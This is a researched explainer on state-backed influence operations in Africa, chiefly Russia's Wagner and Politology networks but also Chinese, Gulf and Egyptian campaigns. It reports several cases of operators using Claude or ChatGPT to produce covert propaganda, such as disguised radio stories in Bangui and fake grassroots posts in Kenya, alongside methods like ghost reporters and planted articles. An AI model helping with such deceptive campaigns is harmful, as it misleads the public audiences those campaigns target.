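# State-backed influence operations in Africa and the use of generative AI

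## What a state-backed influence operation is, and how news travels in Africa

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. It is state-backed when a government runs it, pays for it or directs it, with its own staff or through firms, media outlets and front groups. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used the AI model Claude to write daily content for a local radio station, working pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into stories that read like a local journalist's. The case comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, on misuse it had found and stopped.

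Governments inside and outside Africa run such campaigns to shape opinion about elections, coups, wars and foreign powers. Since about 2023, some have used generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video. Anthropic hosts Claude itself, so it could examine what the Bangui operator asked for and close the account. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot see or stop that use.

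### Who is behind it, and who can show it

Most definitions of an influence operation depend on secrecy, though to different degrees. In *The Breakout Scale*, a Brookings Institution paper, Nimmo (2020) counts only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. Anthropic treats concealment as typical but not required, and considers an intent to deceive or distort sufficient. The difference matters when deciding whether to include a state broadcaster.

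Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads in order to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation. The same rumour can be both, because people who believe a lie pass it on. An influence operation can also use genuine material. In 2016 Russia's military intelligence service stole thousands of emails from the US Democratic Party's national committee and released them. The emails were real, but the service invented the "hacktivist" who supposedly leaked them.

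The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for coordinated, deceptive behaviour by foreign actors in a country's public debate. An operation can count as FIMI even if some of its posts are true, because the term describes how the actors behave. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) treats FIMI as only one part of the field because it also covers governments that run operations on their own citizens. The EU's term leaves out these domestic operations, and that gap matters in Africa. For example, one of Anthropic's cases concerns a pro-government operator in Kenya who prepared fake grassroots posts ahead of the 2027 election.

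A government can speak through openly state-owned media, such as Russia's Sputnik Africa. It can run a covert network of fake accounts and invented journalists. It can also hire private "influence-for-hire" firms, often ordinary advertising or marketing companies, to run operations for it.

In practice, open and covert methods overlap. The Bangui operator worked covertly but coordinated with Russian state outlets, including Sputnik's French-language African service. Another Claude user tried to conceal their identity, and text they produced then appeared word for word on Sputnik Africa's X account. Planted articles also mix the two, since a genuine newspaper publishes a piece that an operation wrote, often under the name of an author who does not exist.

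State backing is hardest to establish when a hired firm runs the operation, because the client is kept secret. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the sites and found no evidence that any government directed the work. The influence operation suited the Congolese government, but nobody has shown that it was state-backed.

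Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, and it can be more or less certain. An investigator may be sure which firm controls an account but only be guessing who hired the firm. If a campaign's message matches a government's interests, that is weak evidence on its own, because sincere supporters and opportunists produce the same content without being paid by the government. Most of what the public knows comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes accounts it removed and names whoever it thinks ran them. Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic, for example, can catch a campaign while the operator is still drafting it, but can't follow the material once it is published.

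### The Breakout Scale

Knowing who ran a campaign does not show whether it worked. Nimmo's paper starts from how hard that is to find out, since outsiders rarely know what the operators wanted. On one day in May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in St Petersburg, covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, and told one side to bring guns. Under a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first assumed the operation was a success but later changed his mind.

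View counts alone don't show how much effect an operation had. Press reports put the agency's potential audience on Facebook at up to 126 million Americans, but that number ignored its other platforms, the fake accounts that inflated its traffic, and how often each person saw its content. Nimmo therefore asks only how far the message spread from the place where the operation put it, which he calls the insertion point. A breakout moment comes when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community, onto another platform or into another medium. He sorts operations into six categories by counting these breakouts.

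| Category | What has to happen | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell back to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | The message reaches new communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading on any | A pro-Chinese spam network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where only its own accounts reacted |
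| Three | The message reaches new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria, before newspapers reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website that an Iranian operation had built |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats the message | The musician Roger Waters called Syria's White Helmets rescue group "fake", a claim the Kremlin had spread |
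| Six | The message brings a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | The leak of the Democratic emails led the party's chair to resign |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can rise or fall over time. The Internet Research Agency was on many platforms with little breakout in 2014, had a policy effect by late 2016, and was getting no breakout by November 2018. Few operations end in Category Three, because a story that spreads on several platforms by itself soon attracts reporters. Hostile coverage also counts, since even a debunking can bring the message to new people.

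The scale roughly tracks reach, meaning how many real people see a message. Engagement (likes, shares and comments) is another rough sign of reach. Neither measures persuasion, a change in belief, attitude or behaviour that the message caused. Nimmo notes that a politician may repeat an operation's claim in a debate and have it rejected. A call for violence gets the top rating, Category Six, even if nobody acts on it. That makes sense for investigators who must decide in real time what to deal with first, but less sense for judging an operation afterwards.

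Nimmo's scale fits radio awkwardly because he built it around campaigns that start on social media and sometimes spread to broadcasters. Category Four therefore usually means that a real journalist has picked something up. Anthropic rated the Bangui operation Category Four partly because other local outlets carried its content, but also because that content aired daily on an FM station. The station was part of the operation, so no editor there had to be deceived. A campaign that controls a transmitter starts close to a level that most campaigns never reach. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a related objection, that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has limits with others.

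### How Africans get their news

A radio station's value to a campaign depends on who is listening and who is online instead. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. The region excludes North Africa, which the ITU counts with the Arab States, where 70% of people were online.

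These estimates are uncertain. ITU (2024) had put Africa at 38% a year earlier, and the lower figure since then more likely reflects a revision than a fall in use, because the agency recalculates past years as data arrive. Its figure for low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the next one, which ITU (2026) released in November, and growth in use alone can hardly explain that increase.

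By a stricter count from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, 28% of Africans used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025, compared with 66% of people in the rest of the world (reported in Camara, *Fracture numérique*, 2026). Mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026), so coverage is not the main obstacle. GSMA points instead to the price of devices, limited digital skills and a shortage of relevant local content.

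The best evidence on how Africans get news is Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing*. Afrobarometer, a survey network, asked people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 where they got news at least a few times a week. Radio came first at 59%, followed by television at 53%, social media at 50%, other internet sources at 38% and newspapers at 13%. The news site Khusoko put the number of interviews at 50,961.

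Afrobarometer's finding that half of respondents get news from social media is compatible with ITU's figure of 36% of people being online, because the two count different people. Afrobarometer interviews adults, includes some North African countries and weights each country equally, while ITU also counts children and weights by population. Neither figure is wrong, but estimates of the audience for a Facebook campaign will differ greatly depending on which one is used.

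Radio news use has fallen 10 percentage points in a decade across the 28 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed throughout. Radio is still the most widely accessible medium for women, rural people, the poor and the less educated. Digital news use has grown more slowly since the end of the 2010s, and the share of Africans who regularly follow news through any medium has barely changed. Phones seem to have moved some of the existing audience from one source to another without creating a new audience.

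Schroeder and colleagues name WhatsApp, Facebook, X and TikTok as central places for political talk among people who are online. WhatsApp has a particular role in organising. Parties in Ghana and Nigeria have used it in election campaigns, and opposition supporters in Zimbabwe have used it to mobilise. Because its messages are private and encrypted, a scale that depends on observable spread works poorly there. A claim could pass through thousands of family and church groups without researchers being able to measure its spread. Only 6% of Afrobarometer's respondents said they had posted about politics or community affairs on social media in the past year.

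### From the phone to the village

Suppose several thousand people see a false post about an election result, including a radio presenter, a teacher, a pastor and somebody's cousin in Paris. The presenter reads it out on a morning talk show and invites callers. The teacher mentions it at work, the pastor alludes to it on Sunday, and the cousin phones home. By the end of the week, people who have never been online have heard about it from someone they know and formed an opinion.

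In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described a two-step flow of communication, in which media reach a well-connected few, who relay the message to everyone else. Schroeder and colleagues apply the idea to African countries, where the connected minority overlaps heavily with the people who set the national agenda, such as journalists, civil servants, politicians, religious leaders and commentators in the diaspora. They conclude that the details which might have exposed a fake, such as an odd account name or a strange photo, can drop out when a presenter retells the story, and that a correction posted online may never reach people who heard the claim on the radio. They add that journalists or election monitors who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake manufactured agreement among the connected minority for the opinion of the country.

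The same conditions can also weaken a campaign, because to reach the many people who are offline it has to pass through presenters, elders and relatives, who may drop the story, mock it or get it wrong. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and say that partial reach limits the threat. Their account is a risk analysis based on a theory and on studies of particular places, so it explains how a claim could spread from online to offline audiences but does not measure how often this happens.

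Media systems differ widely across Africa. In an earlier 39-country round, Afrobarometer found that regular use of digital news ranged from 14% in Madagascar to 82% in Mauritius. Use also varies with education. According to the political science site Good Authority, regular digital news use across 31 countries rose from 40% to 69% among people with higher education between 2014 and 2023. The gap between them and people with primary schooling or less grew from 36 to 47 points, which puts the less educated group at about 22% in 2023.

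Politics varies as much as access does. Schroeder and colleagues describe Mali as a fragmented scene in which domestic and foreign actors compete and few gatekeepers have much control, while in Ethiopia the state can organise and mobilise online supporters. Views of media freedom vary too. In Tanzania 81% of people told Afrobarometer that their media were largely free, compared with 16% in Congo-Brazzaville. Governments can also block social media. Gabon suspended Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and YouTube in early 2026 (Amakoh, Amewunou and Conroy-Krutz, *Africans support media freedom, but often don't see it*, 2026), and such shutdowns have become more common during national elections, according to Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes* (2026). A foreign campaign that depends on Facebook can therefore lose its audience during the election it was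 meant to influence, while one with a radio station can still reach its listeners.

To get a claim into a village conversation, an operator therefore needs a transmitter or a friendly presenter, a place in the right WhatsApp groups, or a name that people already trust. All of these take money or time, as writing the stories used to. What changes if content becomes nearly free to make?

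## Russian campaigns, from the Wagner network to its successors

Russian operators built their African campaigns years before they could use generative AI to write the content, and leaked financial accounts show what the work cost. The campaigns began with Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman who ran the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the Houston rallies of 2016. He also helped to found the Wagner Group, a private military company whose men have served in Libya, Sudan and the Central African Republic (CAR).

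By 2018 Yevgeny Prigozhin was sending political consultants to Africa as well as fighters. *Master and Chef*, an investigation by the Russian outlet Proekt, cites a strategist who had worked in Madagascar as saying that an informal centre in St Petersburg coordinated all the work in Africa.

### Madagascar and the Facebook pages

Madagascar's 2018 presidential election was an early target. According to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer, *How Russia Meddles Abroad for Profit*, Russians arrived in the capital with backpacks full of cash and set up in a resort hotel. They published a newspaper in the local language and hired students to write fawning articles about the sitting president. They got round electoral law to buy television airtime, put up billboards across the country, and paid young people to attend rallies and journalists to cover them. Political Wire's *How Russia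 Meddles Abroad* (2019) quotes the Times's finding that Vladimir Putin approved the operation. The Times based its report on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of the operatives' documents.

Madagascar's incumbent president failed to reach the run-off. According to Meduza's *Journalists say Russian political strategists funded and advised at least six candidates* (2019), BBC reporters found that at least six candidates took Russian money, possibly including the winner, Andry Rajoelina. *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019), a paper for the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports that Wagner first backed the incumbent, then tried to buy off his rivals once he was out. In May 2018 the network had also created Facebook pages named after Madagascan cities. The pages posted nothing until February 2019, two weeks after Rajoelina's inauguration,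 when they began posting what read like his government's press releases.

In October 2019 Facebook removed three networks that it tied to Prigozhin's companies. *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) listed 66 Facebook accounts and 83 pages aimed at eight countries, from Libya to Mozambique. About 475,000, 457,000 and 212,000 accounts followed the three sets of pages, and the operators had spent roughly $87,000 on advertisements. Facebook acted because the operators hid who they were and used fake accounts, not because of what they posted. The operators also worked through the real accounts of people in Madagascar and Mozambique, and through those of Egyptians for the pages about Libya.

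Follower counts varied widely between countries. Four invented Libyan "news networks" had 30,000 to 50,000 followers each, although Grossman and colleagues thought the sudden jumps in followers across the Libyan pages were suspicious. In CAR, the two most important news pages had 2,262 and about 1,200 followers. The smaller one posted 593 times in a year and averaged about 33 reactions, comments and shares per post. One day in October, an "entertainment" page posted 19 memes, none of which got more than two reactions. That is unsurprising in a country where only 7% of people were online in early 2022, according to DFRLab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond*.

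The pages were also less disciplined than one might expect of a Kremlin project. One CAR page posed as the platform of an opposition politician and published four posts in a year, while another in the same set ran a 16-part diatribe against him. In Sudan, the pages supported the government in power both before and after the April 2019 coup. Three Congolese pages mocked leading politicians, including the president, with no clear link to Russian policy. The Stanford Internet Observatory warned that domestic and foreign interests are hard to separate in such cases. The link between the Libyan pages and Wagner rested on a leaked document that the observatory could not verify, though Facebook also attributed the pages to Prigozhin.

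The campaigns continued after the removals. In December 2020 Facebook took down another 126 pages and 211 profiles that targeted Libya, Sudan and Syria. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke* ties that network to people with past links to the Internet Research Agency.

### Radio, crowds and paid articles

Outsiders could see the network's Facebook pages fairly easily, but much of its other activity took place offline. The network developed its offline methods in the Central African Republic.

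Grossman and colleagues were already describing Radio Lengo Songo, the Bangui station that carried the Claude-written stories, as an important part of Russia's information operations in the country in 2019. Anthropic, citing the research project All Eyes on Wagner, reports that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Grossman and colleagues date the group's presence in the country from 2018, so the founding year may be slightly off. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster, which gave them airtime in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training course for foreign journalists. This exchange let them reach listeners who had never chosen a Russian-funded station.

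Local journalists did much of the writing. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African reporter, worked for the Russians for about two and a half years from 2019. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026), an investigation for the journalists' non-profit Forbidden Stories, reports that he earned $50 an article, so three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. He praised Wagner and covered the organisation of protests against the UN. He fled the country by dugout canoe after his employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life.

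The network later took these methods to Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where military juntas had silenced many journalists. A reporter interviewed for an earlier instalment of Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* said the Russians signed contracts with artists, activists and the heads of associations, "who changed their tunes overnight". The network also paid for crowds in Bamako, Mali's capital, and elsewhere. All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) describes a line in its budget sheets for "picket events", meaning paid demonstrations. On 29 June 2024 the network held a rally supporting Mali's junta and the country's entry into the BRICS group of emerging economies, and told its managers that more than 1,000 people came. In Angola, it spent $3,400 on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by the US president, Joe Biden.

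Some of the cultural centres known as Russian Houses belong to the Russian foreign ministry, and others are nominally private. Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026) found in *Sixty Russian agents identified* that agents sometimes use them as a rear base. The network's documents mention four new Russian Houses in 2024, with Niger, Angola, Chad and Guinea among the locations.

Russian state media supply and repeat the campaigns' material. In 2019 the Sudanese and Libyan pages often shared stories from RT and Sputnik, so readers saw Russian state claims under a local name. One of the network's sites in Sudan reposted a Sputnik article denying that Russian mercenaries there had any connection to the Russian government. An Africa Center for Strategic Studies report covered by Daily Maverick (2024) described near-identical messages passing between state outlets, radio stations and official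 statements until they became routine.

A French diplomat left Bangui in January 2026 after three months at the embassy. From March, the local outlets Radio Lengo Songo and Ndjoni Songo ran smear stories against him, as did media elsewhere in Africa. *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) reports that both local outlets appear in the budgets of Politology, the network that now runs Russian influence work in the Central African Republic. Politology's coordinator there had put the diplomat's name on an invoice for a ChatGPT subscription.

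### Who inherited the network

Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny that brought his men close to Moscow. Wagner's fighters in Africa became the Africa Corps, which answers to the defence ministry and its military intelligence agency, the GRU. Wagner's influence operations split in two.

One successor that works openly is African Initiative, a Moscow-based outlet that Russia launched in September 2023 and that calls itself a news agency. Nilsson-Julien (2025) reported in *The African Initiative* that it had 70,000 subscribers across its Telegram channels and ran journalism schools and press trips. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, called it the "main vehicle" of Russian disinformation in Africa and published its findings in June 2025 with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service. According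 to EUvsDisinfo, the EU service's anti-disinformation project, the joint report judged African Initiative to be apparently state-directed, with former Prigozhin associates and people with alleged intelligence ties on its staff. The report also described covert links between African Initiative and a set of fictitious news sites that used AI-generated material.

Those three publishers all oppose Moscow, so they have a stake in this judgement. Bloomberg, though, had already reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), that a 2022 Estonian court case identified the agency's head, Artem Kureyev, as an agent of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Its reporters also saw documents suggesting that he had at times offered European journalists money to plant articles.

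In Burkina Faso, African Initiative works through an affiliated association. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that African Initiative also has staff inside Africa Corps units in Burkina Faso, Equatorial Guinea, Mali and Niger. Citing All Eyes on Wagner, the magazine says these staff recruit by meeting civil society groups, often at the host government's request. They present themselves as part of the military agreement between Russia and the host country and offer to pay for help.

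The other successor, Politology (also called Africa Politology), stayed hidden. It had been Wagner's influence arm, and its staff call it "the Company", a word Wagner employees already used in the leaked document of 2019. According to early accounts, African Initiative and the Africa Corps would absorb all of Wagner's propaganda work, but leaked files show that Politology continued under many of the same people. An anonymous source sent the files, 76 documents totalling 1,431 pages, to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper. Forbidden Stories, All Eyes on Wagner and other partners checked them against open sources and earlier investigations, consulted European security officials, and judged them authentic.

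All Eyes on Wagner and Forbidden Stories conclude that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of Politology at the end of 2023. SVR officers met Politology's head, Sergey Mashkevich, on 15 December, after sending him a questionnaire in which they asked, among other things, how the Company would spend bank transfers in a way that looked normal to Russian regulators. Five days later, a Moscow firm whose director may not exist signed a contract with a small St Petersburg firm through which Politology received money.

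Anthropic reaches the same assessment, but its investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, so the two assessments are not fully independent. There is also little banking evidence. The St Petersburg firm declared a turnover of about $88,000 for 2024, a little over 1% of what Politology spent that year, and nearly everything else moved as cash. Peruchon and colleagues accept that a financial link to the SVR is hard to establish. The case for SVR control is good, but it relies on unnamed security sources far more than the spending figures do.

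### Budgets, staff and claimed results

Politology spent between $7 million and $8 million in the first nine or ten months of 2024. These figures are approximate because the investigators give 7.3 million in both euros and dollars, and end the period in September in one article and October in another. The money also paid for work in Latin America and the Middle East. About two-thirds went to a budget heading called "political science" and the rest to media placements. In May 2024, CAR was the most expensive country, with a budget of nearly $100,000, part of which paid to run Radio Lengo Songo. Mali, South Africa and Niger came next.

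In August 2024 the network placed 516 articles for $340,000, or about $660 each. Prices in Benin reached at most $600, while one article on Libya cost $10,000. That month's placements cost about four times as much as all the Facebook advertising that Gleicher had listed in 2019, although Prigozhin's people had also spent cash that Facebook couldn't see.

By May 2024 the Company had 98 operatives. Investigators have identified at least 60, of whom 17 or more had worked for Prigozhin. Mashkevich ran seven desks from St Petersburg. Six covered political science, media, analysis, sociology, law and translation, and the seventh was for a foundation directed by Maxim Shugaley, a veteran operative. A team of 34 analysts followed 15 countries. The sociologists polled 1,133 people by telephone in the Democratic Republic of Congo in June 2024 and 1,024 in Mali in August. The lawyers drafted a defence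 treaty between CAR, Chad and Cameroon, and the network lobbied four governments for laws against "foreign agents". The head of the media department ordered Facebook accounts from a supplier on Telegram and specified their names, such as Aminata Djerma and Oumar Koudou. Other staff copied the website of the Lobito Corridor, a Western-backed railway project in Angola, and put the copy at an address with one "r" missing.

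In their own reports, the staff claim many successes, including a decisive role in the creation of the Alliance of Sahel States, which Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed in September 2023. They also take credit for Mali's new mining code and for helping to persuade Niger to revoke the French firm Orano's licences at a uranium mine. Before Namibia's 2024 election, they forged a letter that made Britain appear to be secretly financing the opposition in return for oil benefits. They estimate that the story reached 1.7 million people on social media.

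The Namibian figure is suspect. Namibia has about three million people, including small children, so the forgery would have had to reach more than half of them. The staff more likely counted views, or accounts in other countries. The official denial of the letter is better evidence that it spread, since officials seldom deny a story that nobody has noticed. Peruchon and colleagues warn that the staff who wrote these reports praise their own exploits, gloss over failures and sometimes claim other organisations' achievements. They have an obvious reason to do so, since they depend on a secret budget.

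### Ghost reporters and fake experts

In August 2026 the network-analysis company Graphika and Code for Africa, a group of African data journalists and technologists, published Graphika's report *Umbrae Ex Machina* with support from Meta, Facebook's owner. They identified 44 invented people whose names had appeared in African media between 2021 and 2026. Of these, 35 were "ghost reporters", whose names were used as bylines on planted articles. The other nine were fake experts. No long articles appeared under their names, but they were quoted in articles, including some by real journalists in real newspapers.

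The researchers began with websites where earlier investigations had found ghost reporters. They widened the list through open sources, then compared texts to find more names. They have high confidence that 38 of the 44 personas are fabricated and medium confidence about the other six, mostly because those names match real experts whom they could not connect to the suspect articles. They found the content on 138 websites and on at least 113 Facebook accounts and pages, which included real users, coordinated fake networks and official Russian pages. Most of it concerned terrorism and security, with hostility to France, Ukraine and the United States and praise for Russia's paramilitaries. They looked only at English and French content, so the full network is probably larger.

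Separate investigations show how some of these articles got into print. Al Jazeera's *The 'ghost reporters' writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* found that one "geopolitical expert", whose articles had run in more than a dozen African countries, was a persona using photographs of a man who had died. It also obtained a February 2022 WhatsApp message in which a Togolese editor asked a newspaper in Burkina Faso for its terms for publishing an article that was already written. AUBG's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* found a Russian phone number in one document's metadata, in the field for the name of the last person to save the file. The number led to a Ghanaian who had run an earlier Russian troll operation, which posed as a charity and stoked racial tension in the United States in 2020.

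That file and Politology's accounts support the attribution to Russia more strongly than shared talking points could. The accounts prove that a Russian organisation was buying hundreds of placements a month, but they do not document a payment for each of the 44 names. The total of 138 websites does not measure how many people read the articles. A fake expert quoted by a real reporter is probably more useful to the operators than a whole ghost-written column, because readers have no reason to doubt the reporter.

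### What the campaigns changed

None of these investigators measured whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. The strongest evidence of effect comes from CAR, where the operators had a radio station, paid reporters and a route onto the national broadcaster, and other local outlets repeated their stories. Even there, the propaganda's effect is hard to isolate. Wagner supplied President Faustin-Archange Touadéra's bodyguards, and the 2019 pages praised the president and Russia together. The government's supporters had reasons to welcome Russia as its ally, and the president had reasons to let Russia broadcast.

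The timing of events in the Sahel is more suggestive of Russian influence, but does not establish it. The Company wrote a plan for a "confederation of independence", apparently in August 2023, and the three juntas announced their alliance the following month. But the plan was to exploit resentment that already existed, above all of France. The juntas also had their own grievances over France's colonial record and the failure of Western forces to defeat Islamist insurgents. DFRLab observed that anti-French and pro-Russian feeling rose together around the time the last French troops left Mali, in August 2022, but either a propaganda campaign or an unpopular intervention would produce that pattern.

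In some places Russia's standing is older than any of these campaigns. Soviet support for the struggle against apartheid left a bond with the African National Congress (ANC), which still leads South Africa's government. The network also worked on this relationship. Layan and Peruchon (2026) report that an adviser to the party's secretary general allegedly received $3,000 a month from the network in early 2025. Seventeen of the 35 countries that abstained in the March 2022 UN vote on the war in Ukraine were African. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications centre linked to the alliance, see the invasion as having exposed existing differences of outlook, which the Kremlin then set out to exploit.

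*The bear and the bot farm*, from the think-tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Russian disinformation is reshaping public debate and that crises have deepened in every African country where Russia has become the guarantor of security. It finds the widest gap between Russia's promises and the reality in Burkina Faso. If Russia remains popular where its help has disappointed, propaganda would be one explanation and continuing anger at France another. Distinguishing between them would take repeated surveys that also recorded what people had heard about Russia and France.

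The failures are easier to establish than the successes. In Sudan the Company tried to keep President Omar al-Bashir in power, but he lost it. In Chad its operatives worked at President Mahamat Déby's campaign headquarters in 2024 while planning to set him against his prime minister, Succès Masra. That September the authorities arrested Shugaley and his interpreter and held them until November. Angola arrested two more Russians in August 2025 and publicly named them as members of the network. In Madagascar, Russian money went to at least six candidates, and five years later the Company was planning disinformation campaigns to "force" Rajoelina to "seek Russia's help again".

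## Campaigns by China, Gulf states, Western governments and hired firms

China does most of its media work in Africa openly, through state broadcasters and agreements with African newsrooms, whereas Politology hid almost everything it did there. China also runs a smaller covert effort.

### China: free news and paid trips

Li (2024) concludes in *Chinese Media Engagement with Africa and the Role of African Agency* that Beijing wants Africans to see its path to development as a workable alternative to the West's and wants to respond to Western reporting about China. Li drew on more than 100 interviews with Chinese, Kenyan and Ethiopian journalists, managers and officials.

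After a China-Africa summit in 2006, the state news agency Xinhua moved its overseas headquarters from Paris to Nairobi. It now has 37 bureaus in Africa, far more than any other agency, according to *China's Strategy to Shape Africa's Media Space* (2024) from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. The centre is part of the US Defense Department, which has its own interest in the subject. StarTimes, a private Chinese company and Africa's second-largest pay-television operator, formed a joint venture with Zambia's state broadcaster. The Diplomat (2024) treats the venture as a way to shape what local outlets publish. Li is more cautious, because StarTimes has close ties to the Chinese government but mostly wants to make money.

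Chinese state media also supply African outlets with articles and programmes, usually free, which helps those that can't afford foreign correspondents. Readers and viewers may not know where the material came from. In 2019 the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation ran an item praising poverty reduction in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, without disclosing that it came from Chinese state media. The Media Council of Kenya publicly rebuked the broadcaster, which deleted the item. Unlabelled Chinese material still appears from Zimbabwe to South Africa, according to *L'influence grandissante de la Chine dans les médias* (2026), a Radio France Internationale story on allAfrica. To readers, an unlabelled item looks much like a planted article, even though the two organisations may have announced their partnership publicly.

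Journalist training is probably the more effective tool. By 2022 China had trained over 3,000 African broadcasting professionals. Emeka Umejei, a media scholar who worked as a journalist in Nigeria for more than a decade and once went more than 15 months without a salary, interviewed journalists in 14 countries for a book published in 2026. He described the results to Parete in *We Thought We Were Going to Learn About Journalism*. For reporters who go unpaid for long periods, the allowance from a trip to China can pay for a car or a house in the village, and many come home grateful, whatever they thought of the teaching. Some complained that they had learned little journalism and had mostly enjoyed Chinese hospitality.

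When reporters return from a training trip, the Chinese embassy adds them to a WhatsApp group and circulates talking points there. Umejei says the group works "like a leash", because a reporter who writes a critical story may lose the next trip. A few drop out. Li's interviewees said that Chinese contacts asked some former trainees for positive stories, and that some trainees lobbied their colleagues to run more Chinese material, with mixed success. These interviews are good evidence of pressure on reporters but weaker evidence of its effect on coverage. Measuring that effect would require comparing what trained and untrained reporters published.

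Resistance to Chinese influence depends heavily on the country. Kenya has a tradition of investigative reporting, media with their own income and a regulator willing to complain. Even there, editors have sometimes resisted stories about the Chinese-built railway after Chinese officials complained to the Kenyan government. Ethiopia's state media have less money and less freedom, and have sought Chinese help. In May 2019, the Ethiopian News Agency asked China's journalists' association for cameras and training. Xinhua has become the main source of news for Ethiopian state television. Politicians also have reasons to accept Chinese influence. In an interview for Reporters Without Borders' *Personne, pas même les principales élites politiques* (2026), Umejei said that nobody, not even the main political elites, wants to fall out with China.

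China has found African audiences harder to win over than editors. Surveys that Li cites from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa found that people rated CGTN, China's international television network, below CNN, the BBC and Al Jazeera. Umejei thinks Africans doubt that journalists who cannot question China's leaders will question anyone else's, and that this distrust explains Beijing's whole strategy of placing its material in outlets they already trust.

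### China's covert accounts

Meta removed five Chinese networks of fake accounts in 2023, the most from any country that year, but LAist (2023) reported that China's efforts had gained little traction. One network, aimed partly at sub-Saharan Africa, posted allegations about US policy on the continent and worked through a media company registered in London, which recruited freelancers to record scripted videos. One of the network's fake personas partnered with a Ugandan charity, which lent the persona credibility by displaying the persona's logo at an event.

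Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and Franklin, 2023) traced the network to people associated with Xi'an Tianwendian Network Technology, an IT company, but does not identify who hired it. The content attacked Uyghur activists and Taiwanese politicians, which served Beijing's interests so closely that a state client is the natural guess, though unconfirmed.

*Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024), from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, puts more weight on China's covert operations. It counts 189 disinformation campaigns across the continent, attributing 80 to Russia and five cross-regional ones to China. It also describes large numbers of bots boosting Chinese diplomats in six southern African countries, and names China as the main foreign source of disinformation in Zimbabwe, where the campaigns supported the ruling party, ZANU-PF. The campaign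 totals do not measure how many people each campaign reached.

### The Gulf states, Egypt and Turkey

Most documented Gulf and Egyptian campaigns were about wars and the men fighting them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Saudi Arabia favoured Khalifa Haftar, the Libyan commander who attacked Tripoli in April 2019, while Turkey and Qatar supported the government there. In Sudan that year, the same three states favoured the generals who had removed Omar al-Bashir.

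In June 2019 Sudanese security forces killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Khartoum. A New York Times investigation found that within days New Waves, a Cairo marketing company run by a former Egyptian army officer, was offering recruits $180 a month to praise Sudan's military from fake accounts. That August, Facebook removed a network that it traced to New Waves and a similarly named UAE firm, Newave. Its pages also covered the war in Libya and argued for the independence of Somaliland, the breakaway Somali territory where an Emirati company runs the main port.

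Facebook named the two firms but no government. On the same day, it tied a separate Saudi network to people associated with the Saudi government, so it was willing to make such links when it thought it had grounds. The case that New Waves worked for a state therefore rests on its founder's background and on whose interests the posts served, which make it a reasonable inference but fall well short of proof.

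In April 2020 Twitter removed a network run from El Fagr, an Egyptian newspaper. Twitter said that information from outside the company indicated that the network took direction from the Egyptian government, but it did not publish that information. In the same batch, it removed an operation based in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. The Stanford Internet Observatory had alerted Twitter in December 2019 to an Arabic hashtag that called Fayez al-Sarraj, head of the Tripoli government, a traitor to Libya. Sarraj had just signed a military agreement with Turkey. People across the Arab world can read such a hashtag, so tweet counts do not show how many Libyans saw it.

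Sudan's generals went to war with each other in 2023, and the UAE and Egypt took opposite sides. The Africa Center lists both countries as active sponsors of disinformation on behalf of their proxies. Anthropic has since described an operation directed from the UAE that used Claude.

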